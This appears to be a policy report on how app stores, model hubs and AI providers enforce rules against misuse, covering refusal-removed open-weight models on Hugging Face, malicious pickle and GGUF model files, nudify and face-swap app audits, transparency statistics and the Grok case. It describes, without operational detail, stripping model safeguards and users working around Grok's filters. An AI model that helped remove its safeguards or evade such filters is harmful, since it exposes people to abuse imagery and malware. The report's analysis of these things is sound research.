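A platform's copy of a model provider's terms can go out of date. Databricks, a data and AI company, reproduces OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation, but the copy is from October 2025. A customer who relied on it now would miss the rules OpenAI has added since.

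Responsibility for monitoring is harder to pass on, because the company responsible may not have the information it needs. Anthropic assigns monitoring to its Safeguards Team, but doesn't explain in its policy what the team can see when a customer uses Claude through a cloud provider. Microsoft classes third-party models in Azure Databricks as "Non-Microsoft Products", but this doesn't settle who monitors requests to them.

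The deployer is closest to the user and has the clearest duty to act. Aquino advises developers not to rely only on their chosen model's built-in filters, and to check both what users send and what the model returns before it appears on screen. That is sound advice for an honest developer, but if the developer is selling the abuse, a company further up the chain has to do the monitoring. Each of those companies could reasonably assume that another is doing it. A contract could prevent this by naming the company responsible for monitoring and giving it access to the records it needs.

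### Models that no longer refuse

Many AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. People with a model's open weights can alter it to answer most of those requests, and many share the altered versions. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, about 0.2% of its 3 million models. The tags show what the uploaders claim to have done, and a weak model that refuses nothing may be of little use to a criminal.

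In early October, Hugging Face took down one of these models, whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. It left up the same uploader's other unrestricted models and similarly marketed models from other people. One that stayed up was marketed for offensive cybersecurity, and its creators said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one model.

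A clause in Hugging Face's policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The word "designed" is ambiguous. If it refers to the uploader's stated purpose, the hub can remove a model that its author advertises for attacks and keep an identical one with a bland description. That reading fits the October removal, but it hardly explains why the other advertised models stayed. Uploaders could also evade such a rule just by changing a model's name.

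Even a model's advertising can be ambiguous. "Offensive security" usually means a legal trade in which companies pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, but a model made for that trade has much the same abilities as one made for thieves.

Reading "designed" to mean the alteration itself doesn't help much, because removing refusals makes a model more willing to write ransomware but also more willing to discuss drug doses or write a violent scene for a novel. The policy separately bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Taken literally, this might cover any capable coding model that follows instructions, including many unaltered ones. In Gorwa and Veale's terms, the hub would then be judging potential use.

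Anthropic uses the same word when it bans tools "designed to produce" NCII, but it can check a customer's actual requests.

The argument for removing these models is mainly about convenience and scale. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection was "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguished this from offering ready-made copies to everyone. Open-weight models are also becoming more useful for attacks. In September, Anthropic tested the model on which the deleted upload was based and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone. Those results make the danger more credible, although they don't measure how much an altered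 copy would help a beginner carry out a real attack.

The developer of a tool for removing refusals said that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". A security specialist may legitimately need help with an attack that a model with strict safeguards would refuse to discuss, and researchers need altered models to study how safeguards fail. One of the scientists whose work made the alteration possible told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

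Woodward's point mostly holds despite these objections, since friction does put off casual users. But it is a better argument for restricting access to the most capable models than for deleting all 6,500. Hugging Face could require proof of identity and a stated reason before anyone downloads an altered version of a model that does well on attack tests, and leave the weaker ones alone. One of the uploader's remaining models already makes users accept conditions before they can see its files, which is a much weaker check. This would be a capability rule, so somebody would have to run the tests and update the threshold as models improve. Hugging Face's policy already lets it act on new, unlisted risks, so it could publish such a rule instead of deciding model by model.

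### What makes the rules hard to enforce

Documentation for open-weight models is often incomplete. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Almost all of them (99.6%) had a model card, the page that describes a model and its limits, and 75.2% had some safety-specific information, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. More popular models were no better documented, and the company that made a model predicted what its card contained better than the model's popularity did.

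Many model cards warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any tests or the conditions under which its safeguards fail. A deployer could learn little from this warning about whether the photo app's model would resist a request for nudity.

Where a use policy does exist, Chae and colleagues see several obstacles to enforcing it:

- **Notice.** A policy may not bind someone who never saw or accepted it. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.
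- **Conflicting licences.** About 61% of the models had permissive open-source licences. One of the commonest, Apache 2.0, grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, mostly carry that licence, while Alibaba's usage policy appears elsewhere and the model cards don't mention it.
- **Copyright.** Open-source licences are copyright licences, and it isn't settled that copyright protects model weights at all.
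- **Detection.** The maker of an open-weight model usually has no practical way of seeing what people do with their copies.

The proposed remedy is a standard safety card, standard use policies, and new licences that include those policies. This would help inform developers of the rules and resolve conflicts between documents, but it would do little to help detect violations.

A host that also runs the model has more ways to control its use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty controls that apply while a model is running, grouped into monitoring activity, verifying deployers' claims, and enforcing limits. Ansari rated fifteen of them as already having a technical basis in commercial use. Ansari specifies that this rating means only that a major provider runs the underlying technology, not that the control would withstand someone trying to defeat it.

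The controls work when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. A hostile deployer can lie about which model it is running, and Ansari rates none of the twenty controls as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can also remove the controls inside a model, but not those on the host's platform. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, based largely on four vendors' documentation. A second person independently rated seven of the controls, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

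## What hosts report about their own enforcement

Several hosts publish counts of the products they have rejected or removed and the accounts they have banned, usually in an annual or half-yearly transparency report. These counts are the broadest evidence that hosts apply their rules at all, but each host chooses what to count and how to categorize it.

### Apple's figures for 2025

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* has enough detail for a worked example. Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions that year. The total includes updates as well as new apps, and an app counts again each time its developer resubmits it. Apple rejected 2,093,244 submissions, which gives a rejection rate of

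*2,093,244 ÷ 9,100,620 = 23.0%*

Apple rejected more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates in 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). The 2024 totals in 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024* give a rejection rate of 24.9%, so Apple rejected more submissions in 2025 but a slightly smaller share of them.

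Apple also removed 166,899 apps that were already in the store. Developers filed 26,305 appeals against removals, and Apple restored 423 apps:

*423 ÷ 26,305 = 1.6%*

Developers who appealed account terminations succeeded slightly more often. Apple restored 499 accounts after 10,127 appeals, or 4.9%. Apple says both rates are low because most appeals come from developers it removed for fraud or, in the case of apps, for breaking the law.

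Apple rejected 23% of submissions, mostly for reasons that have little to do with safety. It cited its safety guidelines in 151,159 rejections, about 7% of the total, and its performance guidelines, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished apps, in 1,354,418. One submission can break several guidelines. Apple later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected. Some of those developers may have fixed safety problems, and others minor faults such as broken links.

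The removal figures are even less informative. Fraud accounts for 90,608 removals, and another 72,271 come from a clear-out of outdated apps, which Apple files under design. That leaves about 4,000, including 360 for sexual content and 241 for user-generated content. If Apple removed the photo app in the earlier example because it undressed people, the removal might appear under either of those two headings, or under fraud if the developers had hidden the feature. Apple has no heading for AI, so these figures don't show how many nudify apps it removed.

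No one can work out how many harmful apps Apple approved, and we would need that number as well as the number it caught to know how well review works. Apple can't count apps it has failed to notice, but it could recheck a random sample of approved apps and publish the error rate. Without that rate, a change in the totals is hard to interpret, because rejections go up when abusive developers submit more apps, when reviewers get better at spotting them, or when Apple bans something new.

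### Google, GitHub and Anthropic

Google's enforcement totals have been falling. In its security post for 2025, Google reports that it kept more than 1.75 million policy-breaking apps off Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. In 2024 it blocked 2.36 million apps and banned 158,000 accounts, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*, and in 2023 it banned 333,000 accounts.

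Google thinks that identity checks on developers and mandatory checks before review are discouraging bad actors from trying. This is plausible, because a developer who has proved their identity can't easily come back under another name. But the totals would also fall if bad actors had become better at getting harmful apps through. The post doesn't give the number of submissions or appeals, so readers can't do the calculation that Apple's figures allow. The totals are weak evidence either way, because Google could also have presented a rise as a sign of vigilance.

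The number of complaints GitHub reports can depend heavily on the design of its complaint form. Much of its reporting concerns copyright, including claims that a project helps people get around digital locks. GitHub received 645 of these claims in 2025, up 41% in a year, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. The number first jumped in 2022, after GitHub added questions about digital locks to the form and many more people indicated that their complaints involved them. GitHub's *Developer policy update* attributes the 2025 record to a few very large takedowns. A single notice can cover many projects. The summary in GitHub's *Transparency Center*, apparently for 2024, lists 2,023 copyright notices that led to the removal of 31,151 projects. It doesn't separate AI tools from other software.

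Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals every six months. The table combines its *Platform Security* (2025) with three later editions: *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January and July 2026 updates. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
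| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of successful appeals tripled. Anthropic doesn't explain either change. It may have enforced its rules more broadly and caught more innocent people, or its reviewers may have become more forgiving.

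Readers can also learn little about deployers from the figures, because Anthropic doesn't separate businesses that build on its API from people who use its chatbot. Not all the bans concern harm. In 2025 the company described enforcement only in terms of its Usage Policy, but the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) also cites the company's terms of service and list of supported countries. Some users may therefore have been banned only for signing up from an unsupported country.

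Even the units can change from one reporting period to the next. Anthropic counted 5,005 "pieces of content" reported to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the second half of 2025, and 15,079 "reports" in the following six months. These figures don't show that cases tripled, because one report may cover several pieces of content.

### What a court found about app review

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple under competition law, and Apple defended its control of its app store partly on security grounds. The US District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether that control makes people safer in its *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021). According to MacStories, which quotes the security findings, the court saw "little dispute" that completely unrestricted sideloading (installing apps from outside the store) would increase malware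 infections. The court concluded that central distribution improves security in a "narrow" sense, mainly by stopping social engineering attacks, which trick people into installing harmful software.

That finding compares Apple's store with having no gate, so it doesn't mean that reviewers catch most harmful apps. In a 2022 brief to the appeal court, the digital rights group EFF argued that Apple's security justification deserved no weight because the company applied its policies inconsistently and left developers and customers uninformed about them. Apple's May 2026 petition to the US Supreme Court concerned the rules for contempt and the scope of the lower court's order, not the quality of its app reviews.

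Later evidence mostly fits the narrow finding. Google reports that in 2025 its built-in Android scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. Google has an interest in that comparison and doesn't give the total number of outside apps, but the figure suggests that phones face a lot of malware from outside the official store. But MacRumors notes that deceptive apps still sometimes get past Apple's reviewers, and journalists have found nudify apps in both Apple's and Google's stores. The court's reasoning about malware doesn't apply well to nudify apps, because the people who install them aren't the victims.

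### Scanning models for malicious code

Model hubs probably have the best chance of success with automatic scanning. The scanner looks for files that would attack the computer of whoever opens them, and few people have a good reason to upload one. It doesn't have to work out what a developer intends or how a model might affect society.

Most of the trouble comes from pickle, a way of saving data in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a model, and the computer carries them out when it loads the file. An attacker can add other instructions, for example to steal passwords. Newer formats such as Safetensors hold only data, but developers still use pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 929 of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026.

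According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, an antivirus program checks every file each time an uploader saves a change. A separate tool, PickleScan, reads pickle files without running them and compares the functions they would call with lists of safe and dangerous ones. Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also run scans. If any file looks unsafe, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it, but the page does not describe blocking the file.

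Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 2025, the company's scans of 4.47 million model versions had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. But Protect AI flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for, reasoning that attackers can disguise its purpose. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation notes that code inside a model "is not always malicious".

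Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 popular pickle files and found 5,840 marked safe, 2,998 marked with a caution and 21 marked unsafe. They inspected the 21 files marked unsafe and found all of them harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used an ordinary Python function that attackers also use. In a wider test, the scanner PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless models it could scan, or 25.4%.

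In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran four scanners on 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565 models, and a manual check found that 8 of them were malicious. A hub that deleted every flagged model would have removed about 70 harmless models for each malicious one, which is a good argument for warnings over automatic removal.

Better software would help only so much, because malicious models are so rare. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that follows what a file does with each suspicious function and uses a language model to check whether the behaviour makes sense. It caught every malicious model in their benchmark and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. If that rate held across 10,000 ordinary uploads, it would produce about 70 false alarms, many more than there would be real threats.

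Scanners also miss malicious models. Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, loads each model in an isolated environment and monitors its effects on the computer. It found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026. PickleScan detected 23 of those, or 56%, and the best of the other scanners detected 38. PickleScan is only one of the hub's scanners, so 56% isn't the hub's overall detection rate. The comparison also favours ModelShield, because it includes only malicious models that ModelShield found. In the smaller sample, ModelShield caught only 5 of the 8 malicious models.

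Ali and Case class only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer and was downloaded 108 times in three days without any of the hub's scanners detecting it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of hearing about it. In late November, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five more malicious models, with 2,428 downloads, after a scan of all 3.27 million public repositories. These used GGUF, a format that developers generally regard as safer than pickle. Hugging Face then blocked all five, according to *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026).

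The hub probably has the capacity to do more. ModelShield takes about 12 seconds to check a typical model, and one copy can check roughly 4,900 a day. Cisco put the rate of new uploads at one every seven seconds, or about 12,300 a day, when Hugging Face had nearly 1.9 million models. Three copies could have kept up with that, although the test skipped files above 5 gigabytes and a real system would also have to recheck models whenever their owners changed them. Ali and Case recommend both reading files and running them, because reading a file can reveal an attack that never starts during a test, and running it can reveal one that the lists don't cover.

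Users may read too much into a reassuring label. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* and found that security-themed names and claims led them to trust settings in which the researchers had found serious flaws. Scans also check only for danger to the computer that runs the model, so the photo app's image model would pass.

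### Bans and appeals

A wrongful ban can shut down a business, while an unfair scanner warning that stays on a model for an afternoon does little harm. Developers complain about bans without notice and appeals that seem to go unread.

In *GitHub permanently banned my account for using Actions to validate VPN nodes*, a developer describes a run of suspensions in February and March 2026. GitHub suspended the account first because it suspected a break-in and then because of a spam flag, and lifted both suspensions within days. It then objected to particular projects and asked the developer to delete them, but the developer couldn't log in to do so while suspended. On 17 March the developer sent a seven-page legal appeal, and GitHub permanently banned the account about 70 minutes later.

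This is the developer's account, and GitHub may have had reasons that it leaves out. GitHub promises in its appeals policy that humans decide every appeal. If the reviewer also made the original decision and still agrees with it, a second staff member must review the case. Seventy minutes is long enough for two people to read seven pages, but it leaves little time to investigate. Even if the ban was justified, a host shouldn't demand a correction that its own suspension prevents the developer from making.

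Anthropic handles that problem better. Its Usage Policy does not set out an appeal process, but a help page links to an appeal form that people can reach by logging in with the banned account. Individual subscribers banned under the Usage Policy can still export their data. The campaign group No AI Lockout argues that this kind of process leaves ordinary users with "a form and silence", while people with a large following can get their bans reconsidered by complaining in public.

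Anthropic reported overturning 42,000 of 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, or about 0.4%. If those reversals all corrected mistakes, at least 0.4% of the bans were wrong. The share could be higher because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the contested ones, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans in total. The true number is probably well below that, since spammers with disposable accounts have little reason to appeal, but it could still be large. The published figures aren't detailed enough to narrow the range.

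Low success rates for appeals are just as ambiguous. Apple's 1.6% could mean that its removals are nearly always right or that its reviewers rarely admit a mistake. An EU regulation also requires Apple to run a complaints system for businesses that sell through its store. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, processed in an average of 3.96 days. Developers filed 26,305 ordinary appeals worldwide in 2025, so few of them seem to know about the complaints system or expect much from it.

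## App-store review: independent tests and the Grok case

The stores' own figures leave out the harmful apps that reviewers missed, so outsiders have to find them by downloading and trying apps. In 2026 a watchdog group and a team of university researchers tested apps that can turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image, which both stores prohibit.

### Searching the stores

On 27 January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. Its testers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tried dozens of the top results, along with dozens of apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared.

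The testers used photographs of AI-generated women, so the tests exposed no real person. They asked image and video generators to undress a clothed woman. They also checked whether face-swap apps, which put one person's face on another person's body, would accept a naked body.

The testers found 64 different apps that failed: 55 on Google Play and 47 on the App Store, with 38 in both. The broad definition included apps that would put a woman in a bikini but not undress her completely. The testers used only free features, so they had to judge some apps by the paid templates on their home screens.

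One of the 55 closely resembles the hypothetical photo app. Its Polish developer advertised it as a way to try on outfits, Google Play rated it suitable for all ages, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times. When it made a nude image, its own filter classified the result as adult content, but the app still let the user see it. The developer agreed that the app "should not behave in this way" and released a stricter Android version the same day, but said that the iPhone version would take longer.

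AppMagic, an analytics firm, put the apps' combined downloads at more than 705 million and their lifetime revenue at $117 million. The stores take up to 30% of purchases made inside an app, so on these figures their combined commission was at most

*0.30 × $117 million = $35.1 million*

The true figure is lower, because 30% is the top rate and both stores charge many small developers less. Rates also vary by country. Apple cut its standard rate in Taiwan from 30% to 26% at the end of October 2026. Much of the $117 million presumably came from harmless uses of the apps, so the stores earned even less from the abuse itself. But the calculation leaves out anything the developers paid the stores for advertising.

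After CNBC and the group contacted the companies, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps (the group counted 27) and warned the developers of other apps. Google said it had suspended several, and within hours it had removed 31. Each company took down more than half of the apps on its list soon after receiving it, although some had been available since 2024 or early 2025.

In April the Tech Transparency Project published a follow-up, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, on whether the stores' search and advertising systems promote such apps. Testers with new accounts ran seven searches in each store and tried the first ten results, including adverts. Of the 46 different apps that Apple's searches returned, 18 (39%) could show a woman nude or scantily clad, as could 20 of the 49 (41%) on Google Play. In three of Apple's searches, the top result was an advert for one of these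 apps. Google showed a scrolling row of dozens of sponsored apps, many openly pornographic. Autocomplete suggestions led to nine more nudify apps at Apple and two more at Google.

These percentages describe what people find when they look for such apps, and the share among all photo apps is probably much lower. They still reflect badly on the stores. A reviewer with a long queue may miss a bad app, but the stores also recommended these apps and sold them advertising.

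According to AppMagic, the apps in the April report had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in revenue. Some of them had also appeared in the January report, so adding the two reports' totals would count those apps twice. The stores rated 31 of the April apps as suitable for minors.

Apple's reply appears in 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*. The company removed 15 apps, gave the developers of six others 14 days to fix them, and found no violation in the remaining seven. It said it had already rejected or removed many nudify apps on its own initiative, and had blocked many of the search terms before it saw the findings. Google removed seven apps. Its spokesman said enforcement was continuing, and that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets Google Play's age ratings.

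Apple cleared seven of the apps, which suggests that the group's standard is stricter than the store's. Much of the disagreement is about swimwear. The maker of one companion chatbot, which refused to appear topless but agreed to wear a bikini, told the group that swimwear is not sexual content "under any standard definition". The group argues that such images break Google's ban on apps that degrade or objectify people. A fake bikini picture of a classmate can be used to humiliate her, but the group's counts include some apps that do not make nudes.

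The January publicity seems to have changed some apps. When the group retested three apps for the April report, all three had stopped producing nudity but would still put a woman in a bikini.

### The face-swap audit

The watchdog's testers mostly looked for apps that seemed suspicious. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) instead began with an ordinary category of entertainment software. The researchers, from Cornell and Georgetown universities, searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps, 210 from each.

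Only 155 apps were testable. The researchers wanted apps that let a user supply both the face and the body picture, because those allow someone to target a particular person. They excluded 82 apps that had no face-swap feature, 50 that offered only the developer's templates, and 33 that worked only on video, live camera images or group photographs. Another 38 broke down during testing, 43 had disappeared from the stores, and 19 were unsuitable for other reasons, such as language.

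For each remaining app, the researchers tried to swap a clothed person's face onto a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated pictures. The pairs covered men and women with lighter and darker skin, because earlier studies had found that nudity filters work unevenly across these groups. The researchers used the apps' normal controls, paid for access where necessary, and did not try to trick the filters. If an app gave only a vague error message, they repeated the swap with clothed pictures. If the app then worked, they counted it as blocking nudity, and if it failed again, they excluded it as broken.

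| Result | iOS (85 apps) | Android (70 apps) | Both (155 apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four nude swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Blocked some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

70% of the apps had no working safeguard. A few of these displayed a warning against explicit material and then made the image anyway. Of the 16 apps that blocked some swaps, eight failed only on pictures of people with darker skin. A reviewer who tested those eight with one picture of a light-skinned person would have passed them as safe.

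The difference between the stores is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.012). Daffalla and colleagues suggest that policy might explain it, since Google already required apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, while Apple had no specific rule for them. That is plausible, but the two stores' search engines may also have returned different kinds of apps. Even if Google's rule helped, 59% of the Android apps still had no safeguard.

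None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned nudification, but software that puts a friend's face on a film star's body works just as well on a naked one. A developer can create a dual-use app by leaving out a filter, and some probably never considered this use. Those who did had good reason not to mention it, since Google bans apps that claim to undress people, and both stores have removed apps that were marketed for it. The apps still available are therefore likely to be the ones with innocent descriptions. One app invited users to put their face "wherever your imagination dares" and promised not to judge, but this text appeared on a screen inside the app and not on its store page.

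The apps' terms of service were also a poor guide to whether they blocked nude swaps. Of the 109 apps that allowed every nude swap, 36 (33%) had terms that banned sexually explicit content, compared with 11 (37%) of the 30 that blocked them all. Daffalla and colleagues also found no significant link between an app's safety and its popularity, its advertised uses or whether its terms required consent from the people pictured. An app store can therefore learn very little about an app's safety from its description and terms, and has to test the feature with a prohibited image.

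Apple's reviewers sometimes judge an app by what it can do. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *I would like advice on how to address Guideline 1.1*, a developer says Apple rejected a fashion app under its rule on objectionable content, citing "simulating outfit try-ons and styling". According to the developer, the app warned people to use only their own photographs and worked only with the phone's front-facing camera. If that account is accurate, Apple rejected a fairly careful app while its store carried dozens that would accept any two pictures. Banning the whole function is a crude way to prevent abuse, and testing for a nudity filter would better identify which apps are careless.

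Daffalla and colleagues recommend that both stores require such filters and regularly test a sample of image apps. The stores should be able to manage the testing, since three academics tested 155 apps by hand. The law is one obstacle, because staff would have to handle nude images. The researchers want lawmakers to protect testers who use AI-generated nude images in good faith.

Of the 98 tested apps whose privacy policies discussed facial data, 81 sent the pictures to a server and 17 processed them on the phone. In most cases, then, the company running the server could also filter the pictures.

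The audit probably undercounts unsafe apps because it used a single search term and left out video. Filters may also be stricter or looser with AI-generated pictures than with real photographs. However, the audit caught unsafe apps that the watchdog's method would tend to miss. In 61 of the 109 unsafe apps, the researchers had to pay to use the face-swap feature, and testers who stick to free features can't confirm what such apps do.

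### Why removals follow enquiries

Apple and Google kept removing apps when outsiders drew attention to them. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple replied that it had removed three and was closing their developers' accounts (InternetUA, 2026, *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей*).

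By October the stores were blocking the most obvious search terms. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reports that testers who set up accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy could still reach 135 nudify apps. Parental controls didn't prevent this, because both stores base age ratings on what developers report about their own apps. Some apps that the stores removed during the investigation kept working on the test phones.

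Google said it had restricted related searches and suspended the apps that broke its rules. Apple announced its new rule on non-consensual imagery three days after the group asked it for comment. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) dates the announcement to 16 October.

In early November, soon after Apple introduced its guideline on bait-and-switch apps, investigators described a network of more than 400 apps and websites (Gangwar, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, 2026). The apps posed as harmless tools and showed a deepfake interface only after installation. Apple removed 19 of them (AppleInsider, *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network*, 2026). Even a reviewer who tested every visible feature would miss apps like these, so the stores would have to test again after approval.

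The simplest explanation for the pattern is that the stores learned from the enquirers' lists which apps to examine and what was wrong with them, which removed most of the work of enforcement. The audit supports this, since the apps' descriptions and terms would not have revealed the problem. But it doesn't explain why, after the first list in January, the stores apparently didn't run similar tests themselves and find the apps that outsiders found in April and October.

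Reputation probably accounts for some of the timing. The Tech Transparency Project also suspects that revenue has made the companies less vigilant. That explanation seems weak for the January apps, because $35 million shared between Apple and Google is a trivial sum for either. It is more plausible for the October apps, which AppMagic credited with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, putting the commission at up to $1.17 billion. Those apps average about 41 million downloads each, so they must include some very popular general-purpose editors. If a store removed those, it would lose substantial revenue, and millions of people would lose a tool they use harmlessly. In such cases it makes more sense for the store to demand a filter and remove the app only if the developer refuses.

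The link between enquiries and removals may also be weaker than it appears. When Apple rejects a nudify app before release, journalists don't hear of it, and outside testers see only the apps that got through. Some of the 43 listings that vanished during the face-swap audit may have been removed quietly. The tests therefore show that many unsafe apps pass review, but not what share of unsafe apps the reviewers catch.

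### Apple and Grok

The developers in these tests were mostly small companies, and several changed their apps as soon as someone complained. A store has a harder task with a developer that is rich, famous and willing to argue in public. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case. People can use it in its own app or on the social network X, which Musk also controls.

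Around the turn of the year, X users found that Grok would alter photographs of real women to put them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the people in the pictures were children. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 6,700 such images an hour. The notes to the Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cite a *New York Times* estimate of millions within days. The estimates evidently count different things, since 6,700 an hour is only about 160,000 a day.

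In January, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem. In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, Senator Wyden's office quotes their warning that ignoring X's conduct would "make a mockery of your moderation practices". They added that inaction would undermine the companies' claim, in public and in court, that their stores are safer than direct downloads. They contrasted the delay with how quickly both companies had removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

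Both apps stayed in both stores, and Apple did not comment publicly at the time. It later gave its account in a letter to the senators, which NBC News obtained and 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes. According to that account, after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, Apple found that both X and Grok broke its guidelines. It contacted the teams behind them and demanded a plan for better content moderation. The developer then submitted an updated Grok app, which Apple rejected because the changes "didn't go far enough".

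The developer submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not, so it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app if the developer made no further changes. After more discussion and changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

Rejecting an update puts pressure on a developer but leaves the existing version in the store, so people could keep downloading Grok while Apple and the developer negotiated. Because the model runs on xAI's servers, what users could make with it depended at least as much on xAI as on the version Apple approved.

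The approved version was better, but it didn't end the abuse. NBC News found that Grok was producing far fewer sexualised images than in January, but documented dozens of new cases in a single month. Some users had learned to get around the restrictions and put women in towels, sports bras or skintight costumes. The Tech Transparency Project tested Grok's iPhone and Android apps for its April report, and both refused to undress women in uploaded photographs. These findings are compatible because the group asked directly for nudity, while the users NBC News found had used workarounds to get less explicit images. X said in a reply quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* that it bans such images and has "extensive safeguards", including continuous monitoring and filters on requests.

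Apple's contribution to the improvement is uncertain. MacRumors says Apple instigated the changes, but that conclusion rests on Apple's own account, written for senators who had accused it of doing nothing. Britain's media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general were all investigating at the same time, and Indonesia had blocked Grok. Any of them might have led xAI to make the changes without Apple. Apple's threat probably helped, since it was specific and private, and losing access to new iPhone users would have hurt xAI.

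Critics also asked whether Apple would have been so patient with a smaller company. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes the suspicion that both stores treat rich developers leniently. The suspicion has some support, since Apple removed 28 little-known apps in January while Grok got several chances to comply. But Apple also warned some small developers in January, and in April it gave six of them a 14-day deadline. Grok also had many lawful uses, which makes demanding fixes easier to defend than it would be for an app with little purpose besides undressing people. The fairer complaint is that Apple kept the process secret. Until the letter leaked, neither other developers nor the victims could tell that Apple had found a violation or what it had asked xAI to fix.

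Apple's demands also applied only to xAI's own products. In the April tests, the watchdog found another iPhone app running on Grok that generated a topless image from a photograph of a clothed woman. Its Tokyo-based developer said he "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He tightened the moderation settings and kept using Grok.

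## Independent tests of model hubs

A developer who wants to avoid app store review can publish an image editor on Hugging Face as a Space, or browser demo. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, published an audit of how easily people could make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) with such demos. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three studies, which covered the demos' code, the models behind them and the requests that visitors submitted.

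### Filters in the code, refusals in the model

On 25 June 2026, AI Forensics collected the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces in 14 categories of generative AI, up to 100 in each. It then used a language model to search the source code of those that produce images or video for any checks on what users submit or what the Space returns. Senator Margaret Hassan, in a letter to Hugging Face published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote that this review covered nearly 500 Spaces. Only 3%, or about 15, checked their results, and none checked the typed request or the uploaded picture.

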